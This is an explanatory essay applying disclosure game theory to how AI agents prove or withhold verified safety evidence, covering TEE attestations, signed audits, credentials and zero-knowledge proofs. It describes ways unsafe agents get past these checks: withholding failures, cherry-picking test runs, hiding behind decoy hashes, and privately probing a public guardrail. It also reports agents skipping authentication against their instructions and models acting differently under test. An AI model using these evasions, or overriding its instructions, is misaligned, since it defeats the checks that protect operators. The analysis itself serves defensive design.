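# Selective disclosure of verified safety evidence between AI agents

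## What is the problem when safety evidence is optional?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person or company with little supervision, and they increasingly deal with agents that belong to others. Before one agent shares data with another or lets it into a system, it has reason to ask whether the other is safe. The other agent can now offer evidence that can be checked, such as a test result with a laboratory's digital signature or a proof from a processor that a certain safeguard is running. Agents are usually free to show or withhold such evidence, and showing only some of it is called selective disclosure. The economic theory of disclosure games helps to work out when withholding evidence reveals that an agent is unsafe and when an unsafe agent can withhold evidence and still be accepted.

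A manufacturer's purchasing agent needs valves and finds a supplier it has never dealt with. The supplier's agent offers a good price and asks for access to the manufacturer's ordering system and parts drawings, so that it can quote exactly and keep the right stock. An unsafe agent might instead pass the drawings to a competitor, or obey instructions that a stranger has planted in a file it reads. A testing laboratory may have tested the supplier's agent for these failures and signed the result. The supplier's agent can choose whether to attach that result to its request, and the purchasing agent has to decide whether to grant access even if it doesn't.

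The case is close to current practice. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI to negotiate binding deals with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a research report from the software company Salesforce, describes business AI as entering a phase in which agents of different organizations, with competing incentives, persuade, bargain and transact with each other.

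The supplier's agent also doesn't have to show much to take part. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that agents use to find and address one another, each agent has a public "card". According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give a name, a description, a version, a list of skills and the technical details of how to reach the agent. A digital signature is optional, and none of the required fields is for safety test results.

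In game theory terms, the supplier's agent is the sender, because it decides what evidence to show, and the purchasing agent is the receiver, because it decides how to treat what it sees. The sender's type is the private quality the receiver wants to know, which here is how safe the supplier's agent is. The signed test result is an attestation, a statement about an agent that another party can check and the agent cannot forge.

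### Claims and evidence

Suppose the supplier's agent has no attestation and writes that it is safe and handles data with care. The claim takes no effort to write, commits the agent to nothing, and can't be checked. Economists call such a message cheap talk. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, the supplier's agent has no reason to lie about which of two file formats it can read. But the two sides' interests differ on safety, because an unsafe agent wants access at least as much as a safe one does. It would make the same claim, so the purchasing agent learns nothing from reading it.

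Signing the sentence would not change this, since a signature proves only who made the claim. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a way to certify agents' identities. A valid identity in that scheme lets anyone verify who owns the agent, which credentials it holds and what details its owner has published, but the paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee the agent behaves well.

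In a disclosure game, the sender may stay silent or be vague, but it cannot show something false. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses two sellers to distinguish claims that can be verified from claims that cannot. Any third party with a scale can check a jeweler's claim about the weight of a diamond, but no one can check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, mostly because nobody can say precisely what "best" means. The jeweler can still be vague, for example by truthfully saying that a one-ounce diamond weighs at least half an ounce.

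Formally, if t is the sender's true type and D is the set of types that a disclosure leaves open, the sender may choose any D that contains t. The disclosure is complete if D contains only t, and it reveals nothing if D contains every possible type. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) uses a similar rule for AI agents, in which an agent may conceal a capability it has but cannot fake one it lacks. This rule works well when safety depends on having something, such as a working filter, but less well when safety depends on lacking a dangerous ability, because an agent that can hide the ability can look safer than it is.

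The diamond example also obscures the difference between evidence and type. A diamond's weight is the very quality being disclosed, whereas a safety test only samples an agent's behavior, so an unsafe agent will sometimes pass it honestly. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) has a model that fits this case better. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product of unknown quality and may report or conceal each one, but may not misreport any. The buyer must work out what the data imply about the product's quality.

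### What a result reveals, and what silence reveals

The tool for working that out is Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of seeing some evidence from each type into the chance of each type given the evidence. Suppose that out of every 100 unknown supplier agents 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe. The purchasing agent knows these shares but cannot tell which agent is which. Suppose also that a safe agent passes the laboratory's test 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 20 percent of the time. (The figures are invented, and a real purchasing agent would have rough estimates at best.) If all 100 take the test once, the results come out like this on average:

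| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unsafe | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Of the 76 agents that pass, 72 are safe. A signed pass therefore raises the purchasing agent's belief that it faces a safe agent from 80 percent to about 95 percent. In symbols:

P(safe | pass) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.76 ≈ 0.95

Of the 24 that fail, 8 are safe, so a signed failure lowers the belief to one third.

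The same calculation is quicker in odds. The purchasing agent starts from odds of 4 to 1 that the other agent is safe. It multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a safe agent would produce the evidence divided by the chance that an unsafe one would. For a pass, the ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the odds rise to 18 to 1. For a failure, it is 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, so the odds fall to 1 to 2. For the sentence "I am safe", the ratio is 1 because both types write it, so the odds don't change. Milgrom calls one observation more favorable than another if it leads to a better opinion of the product whatever the buyer believed at the start. With two types, the more favorable observation is the one with the higher likelihood ratio.

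Silence is harder to interpret because it has no fixed likelihood ratio. How often safe and unsafe agents stay silent depends on how many of them hold a result and whether they choose to disclose it. Suppose the laboratory has tested every agent, and agents disclose passes and withhold failures. Then the silent agents are exactly the 24 that failed, so the purchasing agent should treat silence like a signed failure, with a belief of one third.

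Now suppose the laboratory has tested only half of the agents, 40 safe and 10 unsafe. The silent group then contains the 50 untested agents as well as the 4 safe and 8 unsafe agents that failed. That makes 44 safe agents out of 62, or 71 percent. Silence is still evidence against an agent, since 71 percent is below the 80 percent at the start, but it is much weaker evidence than before.

Whether the difference matters depends on what the purchasing agent stands to gain and lose. Suppose a deal with a safe supplier is worth 1 and a deal with an unsafe one does damage of 2. Granting access is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the agent is safe exceeds two thirds. If every agent is tested, the purchasing agent turns silent agents away, and the only unsafe agents that get in are the 4 that passed. If half are tested, it lets silent agents in, and all 20 unsafe agents gain access, as they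 would if the test did not exist. Letting silent agents in is still the right choice in the second case, because refusing them would avoid damage of 36 from the 18 unsafe ones but lose 44 good deals, worth 44.

The pattern in the fully tested case is an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by changing strategy alone and everyone's beliefs fit what the others do. An agent that passed would lose its access by hiding the result. The purchasing agent refuses an agent that failed whether or not it shows the result. Given the mix of agents that stay silent, the purchasing agent is right to refuse them, and its belief of one third matches that mix.

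This definition alone allows some odd cases. If the purchasing agent decides to ignore all attestations, no supplier's agent has a reason to send one, and no agent gains by changing its behavior alone. Milgrom considered such an equilibrium unnatural and excluded it by requiring the buyer to act in its own interest on every report it might receive, expected or not. Most disclosure theory includes a similar requirement. When results are graded scores rather than pass or fail, this requirement can lead agents with middling and even poor results to disclose them too, by an argument known as unraveling.

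### Three ways an unsafe agent can pass

Apart from the 4 in 20 that pass the test by luck, an unsafe agent has three routes into the manufacturer's systems.

The unsafe agent can withhold a bad result. Here the purchasing agent knows that the laboratory has tested every supplier's agent, so it can infer that a missing result is a bad one. The unsafe agent gets in only if the purchasing agent fails to make this inference or grants access despite it. This may happen because of an oversight in the access policy. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for secure dealings between agents, has the two sides attest to each other, after which an access policy can evaluate the requester's attributes and determine what it may do. Whoever writes such a policy has to specify how to treat a missing attribute. If they overlook this, the policy may well ignore a missing test result, and the purchasing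 agent will proceed as though the chance of safety were still 80 percent.

A supplier can also mislead by choosing which evidence to disclose. Suppose it has its agent tested five times and attaches only the best result. An unsafe agent that passes one run in five has about a two in three chance of passing at least one of five independent runs, and the signature on that pass is genuine. The purchasing agent assumes there was only one test, so it trusts the result far too much. Salesmen do something similar with comparisons. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a review of the theory, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime than some of the competing models the customer has considered. Every figure in the chart can be accurate, but the customer would still want to know about the competitors it leaves out.

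The remaining route for an unsafe agent is to pass as one that nobody ever tested. This happens in the half-tested case above, where 8 unsafe agents with a signed failure sit among 50 agents that have nothing to show. Withholding a result and hiding among the untested look the same from outside, since the agent shows nothing in either case, but they differ in what the purchasing agent knows. If it knows that a result exists, more suspicion is enough to keep the unsafe agent out. If it does not, suspicion also falls on the honest untested agents, and the manufacturer loses deals. Suspicion of silent agents does not help against cherry-picking.

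Cherry-picking and hiding among the untested both depend on the purchasing agent not knowing how much evidence the other side holds. An operator can also combine the two, for instance by running five tests, failing all of them and presenting its agent as new to the market. Milgrom recognized the underlying problem in 1981. His basic model assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but he suggests letting the number of results vary in a way the buyer cannot verify. He does not pursue the idea.

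### Where the question comes from

In the 1970s, economists studied an earlier version of this problem, called the "lemons" problem after bad used cars. If buyers cannot tell good items from bad ones, everything sells at one price, and the sellers of bad items have an incentive to keep quiet. Grossman, extending earlier work with Oliver Hart on takeover bids, asked whether the law has to force sellers to disclose what they know or whether a ban on lying is enough. His article focuses on a single seller whose customers have never bought from it and never will again, since such a seller has the most to gain by misleading them. The supplier's agent is in much the same position in its first contact with the manufacturer.

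Grossman also considered quality that nobody can check directly. A warranty can help signal it, because a breakdown is easy to verify even when good construction is not. A supplier could do the same by promising to pay for any leak of the drawings, provided that the manufacturer could trace the leak.

In an article published the same year, Milgrom gave the name "persuasion games" to situations in which an interested party tries to influence a decision by choosing which data to provide. He had regulators and courtrooms in mind as well as shops.

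Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, applied these ideas to AI. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asked why highly capable AI systems would enter a conflict they would all rather avoid. One answer is that each has private information, such as its strength or willingness to fight, and an incentive not to disclose it. Clifton cites Grossman and Milgrom for cases in which agents reveal everything simply because verifiable disclosure is possible, but adds that the conditions for this do not always hold. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) modeled agents that disclose only to counterparts that have made suitable commitments. This work mostly concerns private information about strength and resolve, but much the same argument applies to safety. An agent knows more about its own safety than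 its counterpart does, and that information affects how the counterpart should act.

Clifton also distinguishes agents that are unable to disclose from agents that are able to but lack the incentive. To tell which kind of silent supplier it is dealing with, the purchasing agent needs some idea of what an agent in the supplier's position could have proved. Grossman's jeweler could easily prove a diamond's weight, since anyone can put it on a scale. What an AI agent can prove depends on what tests, signatures and hardware can establish about a program running on somebody else's machine.

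## What can one AI agent prove to another about its safety?

The purchasing agent cannot inspect the supplier's computers, and the supplier wouldn't want it to, since its own agent's instructions and tools are trade secrets. The purchasing agent can receive signed statements, whose worth depends on who holds the signing key and what the signer could observe.

### How a processor attests to a program

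A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields a program from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. Phones use TEEs to protect cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". A TEE can also produce a signed proof of which program it is running. The proof relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing one character changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

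Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the procedure for a public program that receives an input x and returns an output r:

1. When the program loads, the TEE computes a hash of its code. This hash is the measurement, m.
2. The program runs and asks the TEE for an attestation document. The document contains m and a second hash, d = Hash(x, r), which covers the input and the output. The hardware signs the document with a protected key, and a chain of certificates links that key to the platform's provider, such as Amazon or Intel.
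3. The other party checks the signature against the provider's published key. It then computes the measurement that the public code should have, compares it with m, and checks that hashing x and r gives d.

A forged document fails the signature check, and a modified program has the wrong measurement. If someone attaches a genuine document to a different answer, d doesn't match.

The program has to be public, because otherwise the receiver has nothing to compare the measurement with. But after the TEE has measured the program, the program can load private material that the measurement doesn't cover. That material can include the supplier's whole agent, so the supplier can prove that a known program controls its agent without revealing the agent.

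### Signing a test result

In a safety test, the developer won't give the auditor the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), and the auditor won't give the developer the test questions, because the developer could tune the model to them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) has both sides send their material to a trusted execution environment (TEE) instead.

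The TEE starts from a public program, creates an encryption key and attests to it. The developer and the auditor each check that attestation and upload their files, encrypted so that only the TEE can read them. The TEE runs the test, produces one overall score, and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The statement goes into a public log. When somebody later uses the model, a TEE loads it, compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if the two differ. Each response comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the score and the prompt, so the purchasing agent would know that it was dealing with the model that earned the score.

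Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's TEEs and used it to run a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On a test of harmful conversations, the model gave toxic answers 2.4 percent of the time in the TEE and 2.6 percent on an ordinary graphics chip. On a test of general knowledge, its accuracy was 51.4 percent in the TEE and 58.9 percent on the graphics chip. Much of that gap probably arose because the model had to be compressed to fit in the TEE's limited memory.

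Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost $5.80 in the prototype's TEE, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. Most of the difference arose because Amazon's TEE runs on ordinary processors, which are slow at this work; the TEE itself roughly doubled the cost. The prototype ran at under two tokens a second, so a 500-token reply would take more than four minutes. A developer might accept that for a single test but is unlikely to accept it for every conversation afterwards. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in TEEs to bring the overhead down to about five times.

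Compression also affects what the score means. A developer may test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. The attestation doesn't establish that the two behave alike.

### Proving that a safeguard ran

Jin and colleagues' system attests that an agent's guardrail is in use during a conversation. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's messages and actions and blocks those that break its rules. Many developers say that their agent has one, but a user of a remote agent can't tell whether this is true. In the system, a public program containing the guardrail runs in a TEE, loads the developer's private agent, and passes all of the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. Each response can carry a fresh attestation.

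They tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and talk to people and other agents on messaging platforms. To test the checks, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's response in 100 more. The checks caught every change. Running in the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower. Creating an attestation took a tenth of a second and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, which is less than $5 a day but 18.5 times as much as a machine that could run the agent without a TEE.

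The guardrail is the weak point. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, so nearly half could have passed with a valid proof attached. Since the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can also test wording on a private copy until something gets through. And if the public program has a flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent can bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest admitting only agents that consist of text instructions, and they warn developers not to advertise the proof as proof of safety.

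In the supplier example, the attestation makes it almost certain that the guardrail ran. How much this should raise the purchasing agent's belief that the supplier's agent is safe depends on what share of unsafe agents could show the same proof. If most unsafe agents come from careless developers who never installed a guardrail, few could show it, and the proof is strong evidence of safety. If most come from malicious developers, nearly all could show it for $5 a day, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the proof should barely change the purchasing agent's belief.

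### Credentials that carry test results

If a laboratory issues its result as a verifiable credential, the supplier can show it to every new customer without involving the laboratory again. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed record of claims about its holder that any party can check. Here the laboratory is the issuer, the supplier's agent is the holder, and the purchasing agent is the verifier. Designs for agents often pair credentials with decentralized identifiers, which are names that an agent's operator creates without a central registry. The agent proves that a name is its own by signing with the matching private key.

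*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a credential could carry a test result. The issuer runs a benchmark on the agent and records the benchmark's name and version, the score, and a link to the full report. At the start of an interaction, the verifier sends a random number, and the holder signs it together with the credential, which stops a third party from replaying an old message. The verifier then checks that the credential belongs to this agent, that it hasn't expired, and that its issuer is on the verifier's list of trusted issuers. In trials on an Ethereum blockchain test network, the whole exchange, including a short task to show that the agent was working, took about 13.5 seconds, even with 50 pairs of agents at once. Registering an identity would have cost an estimated $0.88 on the main network.

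*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentFacts, a format for signed descriptions of agents, with fields for evaluations, audits and certifications. The paper presents it as an extension of the A2A agent card, whose contents the agent's operator declares without outside confirmation. An AgentFacts document can include claims that a third party has audited and signed, but the format does not require this. In the paper's example, a Salesforce translation agent has a certification issued by Salesforce itself.

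Checking a credential also requires software that carries out every step. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025), language models ran the procedure, and ordinary code handled only the cryptography. Success varied widely by model and setup. Some models misspelled or dropped fields while passing a credential along, which made its signature invalid. In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, but the two agents agreed that checking one side was enough and went ahead, against their instructions. The team plans to have fixed code handle the credentials instead.

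AgentFacts is a proposal, and the other two systems are research prototypes. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, surveyed the field in April 2026 and found that the most mature tools identify software without assessing it. The payments company Block, for instance, runs a system in production that gives programs short-lived certificates of identity. One company, Indicio, already issues credentials to agents about their capabilities, permissions and origin. A purchasing agent today could therefore often establish whose program it is talking to, but it would seldom find a safety result in a standard form. (How much safety evidence developers publish at all is a separate matter.)

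### Showing part of a credential

A credential may contain more than its holder wants to show. In November 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published SD-JWT, a format that allows parts of a credential to be hidden without breaking its signature (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025, *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*).

Suppose the laboratory ran five tests on the supplier's agent and wants the supplier to be able to show each result separately. For each result it draws a long random string, called a salt, and computes

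h = Hash(salt, name of the test, result).

It signs a credential that contains the five hashes and gives the supplier the salts and results. To show that its agent passed the data-leak test, the supplier sends the credential with the salt, name and result for that test. The purchasing agent hashes these last three together and looks for the hash in the signed list. It can't read the other four results. Each result is either a pass or a fail, so without the salts, the purchasing agent could hash "planted instructions, pass" and "planted instructions, fail" and see which hash was in the list.

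However, the purchasing agent can count the hashes. It sees five, of which the supplier has opened one. In the standard's example, a credential about a person contains ten hashes and the holder opens four, leaving six visible but unopened. A receiver with this count can ask why the other results are missing, whereas one that sees only a single signed pass wouldn't know whether there were any.

The standard also lets the issuer obscure how many results are hidden. An issuer may add decoys, which are hashes of random numbers with no claim behind them, and a receiver can't tell a decoy from a hidden result. Four closed hashes may then stand for four hidden results, or for none. The credential doesn't have to show whether it contains decoys, so the receiver can't be sure of the count even when there are none, unless the issuer is known never to use them. An issuer can also put a list of results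 behind one hash, which makes the count too low.

Decoys protect privacy by hiding the number of entries in a personal record, which can itself be revealing. But in safety evidence, they can make an agent that took five tests and failed four look like one that took only one. The laboratory can prevent this by printing the number of tests in plain text in every credential, because Fett and colleagues let the issuer, here the laboratory, decide which claims the holder may hide. However, that number covers only that credential, and the supplier may have others from other laboratories.

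### Proving a score is high enough

With salted hashes, the supplier can either reveal an exact score or withhold it. It may want to show only that its score is above the manufacturer's minimum, perhaps because exact scores would help competitors. Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible. Otsuka and colleagues define them as protocols that let one party prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

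A simple scheme based on repeated hashing shows how this can work. Suppose the supplier's agent scored 87 out of 100 and the manufacturer requires 80. The laboratory picks a random secret number and hashes it 87 times, each time hashing the previous result. It signs the final value and gives the supplier the secret number. To prove a score of at least 80, the supplier hashes the secret 7 times and sends the result. The purchasing agent hashes that value 80 more times and arrives at the signed value. A supplier with a score of 75 has a secret only 75 hashes away from its signed value. To find a number 80 hashes away, it would have to run the hash function backwards, which nobody can do in practice. The value the purchasing agent receives looks random whether the true score is 80 or 100, so the purchasing agent learns only that the score is high enough.

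Full zero-knowledge proofs extend this to almost any statement a computer can check, such as "a laboratory on your list signed my score, the score is at least 80, and the credential has not expired". The prover's software translates the statement into equations and proves that it has secret numbers that solve them, while random masking keeps the numbers hidden. In Grossman's terms, such a proof discloses only that the prover's type is 80 or higher, like the jeweler's vague but truthful claim about the diamond.

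The proof is practical for a score that a laboratory has already signed. Proving in the same way that a model produced its test answers is much harder, and Schnabl and colleagues say existing methods are orders of magnitude slower than theirs. Raskar and colleagues list zero-knowledge credentials as future work for AgentFacts.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Passing a safety test is evidence about how an agent handles prompts like those in the test. If an agent handles 500 test prompts without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on prompts of the same kind is below 0.6 percent, which still allows up to 60 failures in 10,000 requests. That figure doesn't apply when someone is searching for a prompt that makes the agent fail. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent with valid credentials can act outside its mandate a moment later if it reads instructions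 that someone has planted. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

The agent may have changed since the test. A hash of the model reveals a change in the weights, but an agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, tools and memory, and an operator can alter all of these without changing the model. Credentials expire to limit this problem. The certification in the AgentFacts example lasts a year, though a developer may update the software every week. The design also allows credentials that last less than five minutes, but renewing the signature doesn't repeat the test.

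A genuine score can also come from a poor or irrelevant test. The sample credential in AgentDID reports a score of 0.785 on AgentBench, which measures how well an agent plans and uses tools. That score would not help the manufacturer judge whether its drawings are safe. Attestable Audits keeps the test questions secret, so the purchasing agent has to trust the auditor, or a regulator who has seen the questions, about whether the test is good.

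The reliability of all this evidence depends on its issuer. Xu and colleagues assume that issuers do their work correctly when they prove their system secure. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues do not settle who should decide which issuers to trust, though they suggest adapting the European Union's official lists of trusted issuers, which now serve people and companies. Amazon is the issuer for both TEE systems described above, which ran on its hardware, so a receiver has to trust Amazon to measure programs correctly and protect its keys. Researchers have also broken the protections of several other TEEs.

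A valid attestation also doesn't show what other evidence the sender holds. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) designed a way to prove that an agent's output is genuine even if the company hosting the agent is malicious. Their guarantees cover only the outputs that the host delivers, and they assume that a malicious host may withhold outputs or show only favorable ones. Cryptography can stop a supplier from forging a passing test result, but whether the supplier discloses a failed test depends on what it expects the purchasing agent to conclude if it discloses nothing.

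## Why would an agent with poor results ever show them?

Suppose the laboratory grades every supplier's agent from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest), and the five grades are equally common. The purchasing agent knows that every supplier holds a signed grade. It can grant many levels of access, from a single price list to the whole ordering system, and it grants more access the higher the grade it expects. Every supplier wants as much access as possible.

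If no supplier shows its grade, the purchasing agent treats each one as a 3, the average. Suppliers with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing their grades. Once they do, the silent suppliers are those with grades 1, 2 and 3, whose average is 2. A supplier with a 3, which had nothing to gain before, now does better by disclosing. That leaves grades 1 and 2, so the agent treats a silent supplier as a 1.5. A supplier with a 2 therefore shows its poor grade too, and the agent can conclude that any supplier still silent has a 1.

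| Grades still silent | What silence is worth | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

A supplier with a poor grade shows it because the purchasing agent would otherwise assume the grade was even poorer, an effect called unraveling. Only a supplier with the lowest grade, a 1, has nothing to gain from disclosing, since it gets the same treatment either way.

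The rounds are steps in an argument that both sides can work through before anyone sends a message. Each round removes about half of the remaining grades, so seven rounds are enough for a scale from 1 to 100.

Grossman illustrated the argument with a seller of apples. Customers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. If the seller says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Customers can work this out without any experience of the seller, by asking which sellers would profit from saying so little.

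A vague claim gets a supplier no more access than the worst case it allows, even if the claim is a cryptographic proof that a score meets a threshold. Suppose a supplier scored 87 but proves only that it scored at least 80. If it could have proved more, and the purchasing agent gives more access for an 87 than for an 80, the supplier will get only the access due to an 80.

### Why no other outcome lasts

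The rounds above start with every supplier silent, so they don't rule out other stable patterns of concealment, such as suppliers with a 2 and a 5 both sending the same vague message. Milgrom proved that no such pattern is stable if the buyer buys more whenever its opinion of the product improves. In every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to all reports, it learns everything the supplier knows that matters to the purchase.

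The proof compares averages. Let t be a supplier's true grade, and let b(t) be the grade that the purchasing agent expects after seeing whatever a supplier with grade t chooses to show. Then:

- b(t) ≥ t for every grade, because a supplier can always show its grade and have the purchasing agent treat it as a t.
- The average of b(t) over all suppliers equals the average of t, because beliefs that follow Bayes' rule are right on average.

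If b(t) were above t for even one grade, and below t for none, the average of b(t) would exceed the average of t. So b(t) = t for every grade. The purchasing agent can overrate one supplier only if it underrates another, and the underrated supplier can correct the error. When the suppliers with the 2 and the 5 send the same message, the purchasing agent rates both at 3.5, so the supplier with the 5 stops sending it.

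If even suppliers with a 1 disclose, no supplier stays silent, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the purchasing agent should believe about a supplier that did. If the agent would expect more than a 1 from a silent supplier, suppliers with a 1 would prefer to stay silent. Full disclosure is therefore stable only if the agent would assume that a silent supplier has a 1. Milgrom called this attitude "extreme skepticism".

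*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes two arguments here. The first shows that full disclosure is an equilibrium, because no agent has a reason to conceal if the receiver assumes the worst about silence. The second, stronger argument shows that it is the only equilibrium, because every group of types that send the same message contains a type that would strictly gain by leaving the group. The first argument can hold when the second fails.

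### What the argument needs

The purchasing agent has to know that every supplier holds a grade. If some have none, it will rate a silent supplier above a 1, as happened when the laboratory had tested only half of the agents. Disclosure also has to be free. If the purchasing agent rates a silent supplier at 1.5, a supplier with a 2 gains only half a grade by disclosing, and a modest fee could deter it.

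Suppliers must be unable to fake the evidence, or those with a 5 could not set themselves apart. Signatures and hardware proofs meet this condition well, but the evidence must also be precise enough to separate the grades. If the laboratory signs only certificates for "grade 3 or higher", suppliers with a 3, a 4 and a 5 all show the same document, and the purchasing agent treats each of them as a 4. Certificates for "at least 2", "at least 3" and so on would be enough, even without exact grades, because each supplier could then prove a claim that no supplier with a lower grade could. Mathis's *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* gives more general conditions under which full disclosure is possible when senders can prove only part of what they know.

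Every supplier has to want the purchasing agent to think it safer. The equivalent condition often fails for other kinds of information. Ali and colleagues consider a buyer that can prove to a monopolist exactly how much it values a product. The monopolist would then charge that full amount, so the buyer would gain nothing from the proof. They found that the possible equilibria in such settings range from full disclosure to none. A safe agent could be in a similar position if the proof of its safety also revealed something the other side could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe cases in which agents with private information can cooperate fully only if they can make disclosure conditional.

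Finally, the purchasing agent has to draw the skeptical inference. If it kept treating silent suppliers as 3s, those with a 1 or a 2 would stay silent and benefit. A purchasing agent that stops after one round of this reasoning and values silence at 2 will get suppliers with a 3 to disclose, but it will still overrate those with a 1. Experiments have examined whether people carry the reasoning far enough.

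### When the decision is yes or no

In the example, a slightly better opinion always earned a supplier slightly more access. Milgrom's buyer can likewise buy any quantity. But in many access decisions, the purchasing agent either connects the supplier to the ordering system or doesn't.

Suppose a supplier's safety score is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the purchasing agent grants access whenever it expects a score of at least 0.5. If all suppliers stay silent, the agent expects a score of exactly 0.5 from each and admits them all. No supplier would then gain by disclosing, since one with a score of 0.9 would only keep the access it already has, and one with 0.1 would lose it. Universal silence is therefore an equilibrium. Milgrom's requirement doesn't rule it out, because this purchasing agent would act on any score it saw.

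In another equilibrium, suppliers that score at least 0.5 show their scores, and the purchasing agent refuses the silent ones, whose scores average 0.25. A supplier with 0.9 would lose its access by staying silent. A supplier with 0.1 is refused whether or not it shows its score, so it has no reason to prefer either.

The manufacturer does better in the disclosure equilibrium than in the silent one. If admitting a supplier is worth its score minus 0.5, the suppliers admitted under universal silence are worth 0 on average, which is no better than refusing everybody. Under disclosure, the manufacturer admits half the suppliers, and these are worth 0.25 each on average, or 0.125 per applicant. In the silent equilibrium, the tests are worth nothing to the manufacturer, even though every supplier has a result, could show it for free and knows that the purchasing agent would believe it.

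If the bar were below 0.5, the receiver would have even more reason to accept silence. With a bar above the average, senders can't all stay silent and be accepted, but they can still withhold information. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, work through a case with the same spread of scores and a bar of 0.75. Senders above 0.5 prove only that they are above 0.5. Their average is 0.75, so the receiver accepts the whole group, even though half of it falls short of the bar. Senders below 0.5 can't truthfully make the claim, and those above 0.75 have no reason to say more. The same result holds for any bar b above 0.5, because scores from 2b − 1 to 1 average exactly b and half of them lie below b.

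With three possible responses, an equilibrium can group good results with poor ones and leave out those in between. In Shishkin and colleagues' example, a buyer may buy nothing, a product, or the product bundled with an add-on. The buyer wants an expected quality of at least 0.5 for the product and 0.75 for the bundle. If the seller earns half as much from the product alone as from the bundle, its best equilibrium sells the bundle when quality is above 11/16 or between 1/4 and 5/16. The seller proves only that the quality lies in one of these two ranges, which together average 0.75. Products of middling quality sell without the add-on, even though they are better than those in the lower range. A full zero-knowledge proof could express such a claim, which an ordinary certificate cannot.

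A sender stays in a group only if it earns at least as much there as it would by proving its own score, which limits how far the group can extend. If the product alone earns 0.6 of what the bundle does, the seller would ideally sell it alone at qualities up to 53/64, or about 0.83. But a seller whose quality is above 0.75 would earn more by proving it and selling the bundle, so the group has to stop at 0.75.

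Finer access levels therefore leave less scope for withholding. Suppose the purchasing agent has ten levels, one for each tenth of the scale. It can't underrate any supplier by more than a tenth, because that supplier would get a higher level by showing its score. Since the agent's beliefs are right on average, it can't overrate suppliers by more than a tenth on average either. A few suppliers with very low scores might still do well by withholding them, but with a continuous scale Milgrom's result returns.

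Full disclosure is still an equilibrium with two levels, and Shishkin and colleagues find that it is the one the receiver prefers. Which equilibrium arises depends on what the two sides expect of each other. A manufacturer might influence those expectations by publishing a policy of refusing every supplier that doesn't prove a score above the bar. If suppliers believe the policy, all those above the bar will comply and only those below it will stay silent, so the manufacturer will have no reason to make exceptions.

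### When both agents hold evidence

The supplier also takes a risk, since the purchasing agent might leak its prices to other suppliers. If both agents hold safety grades, each is both a sender and a receiver, and each has to consider how the other will respond to its disclosure.

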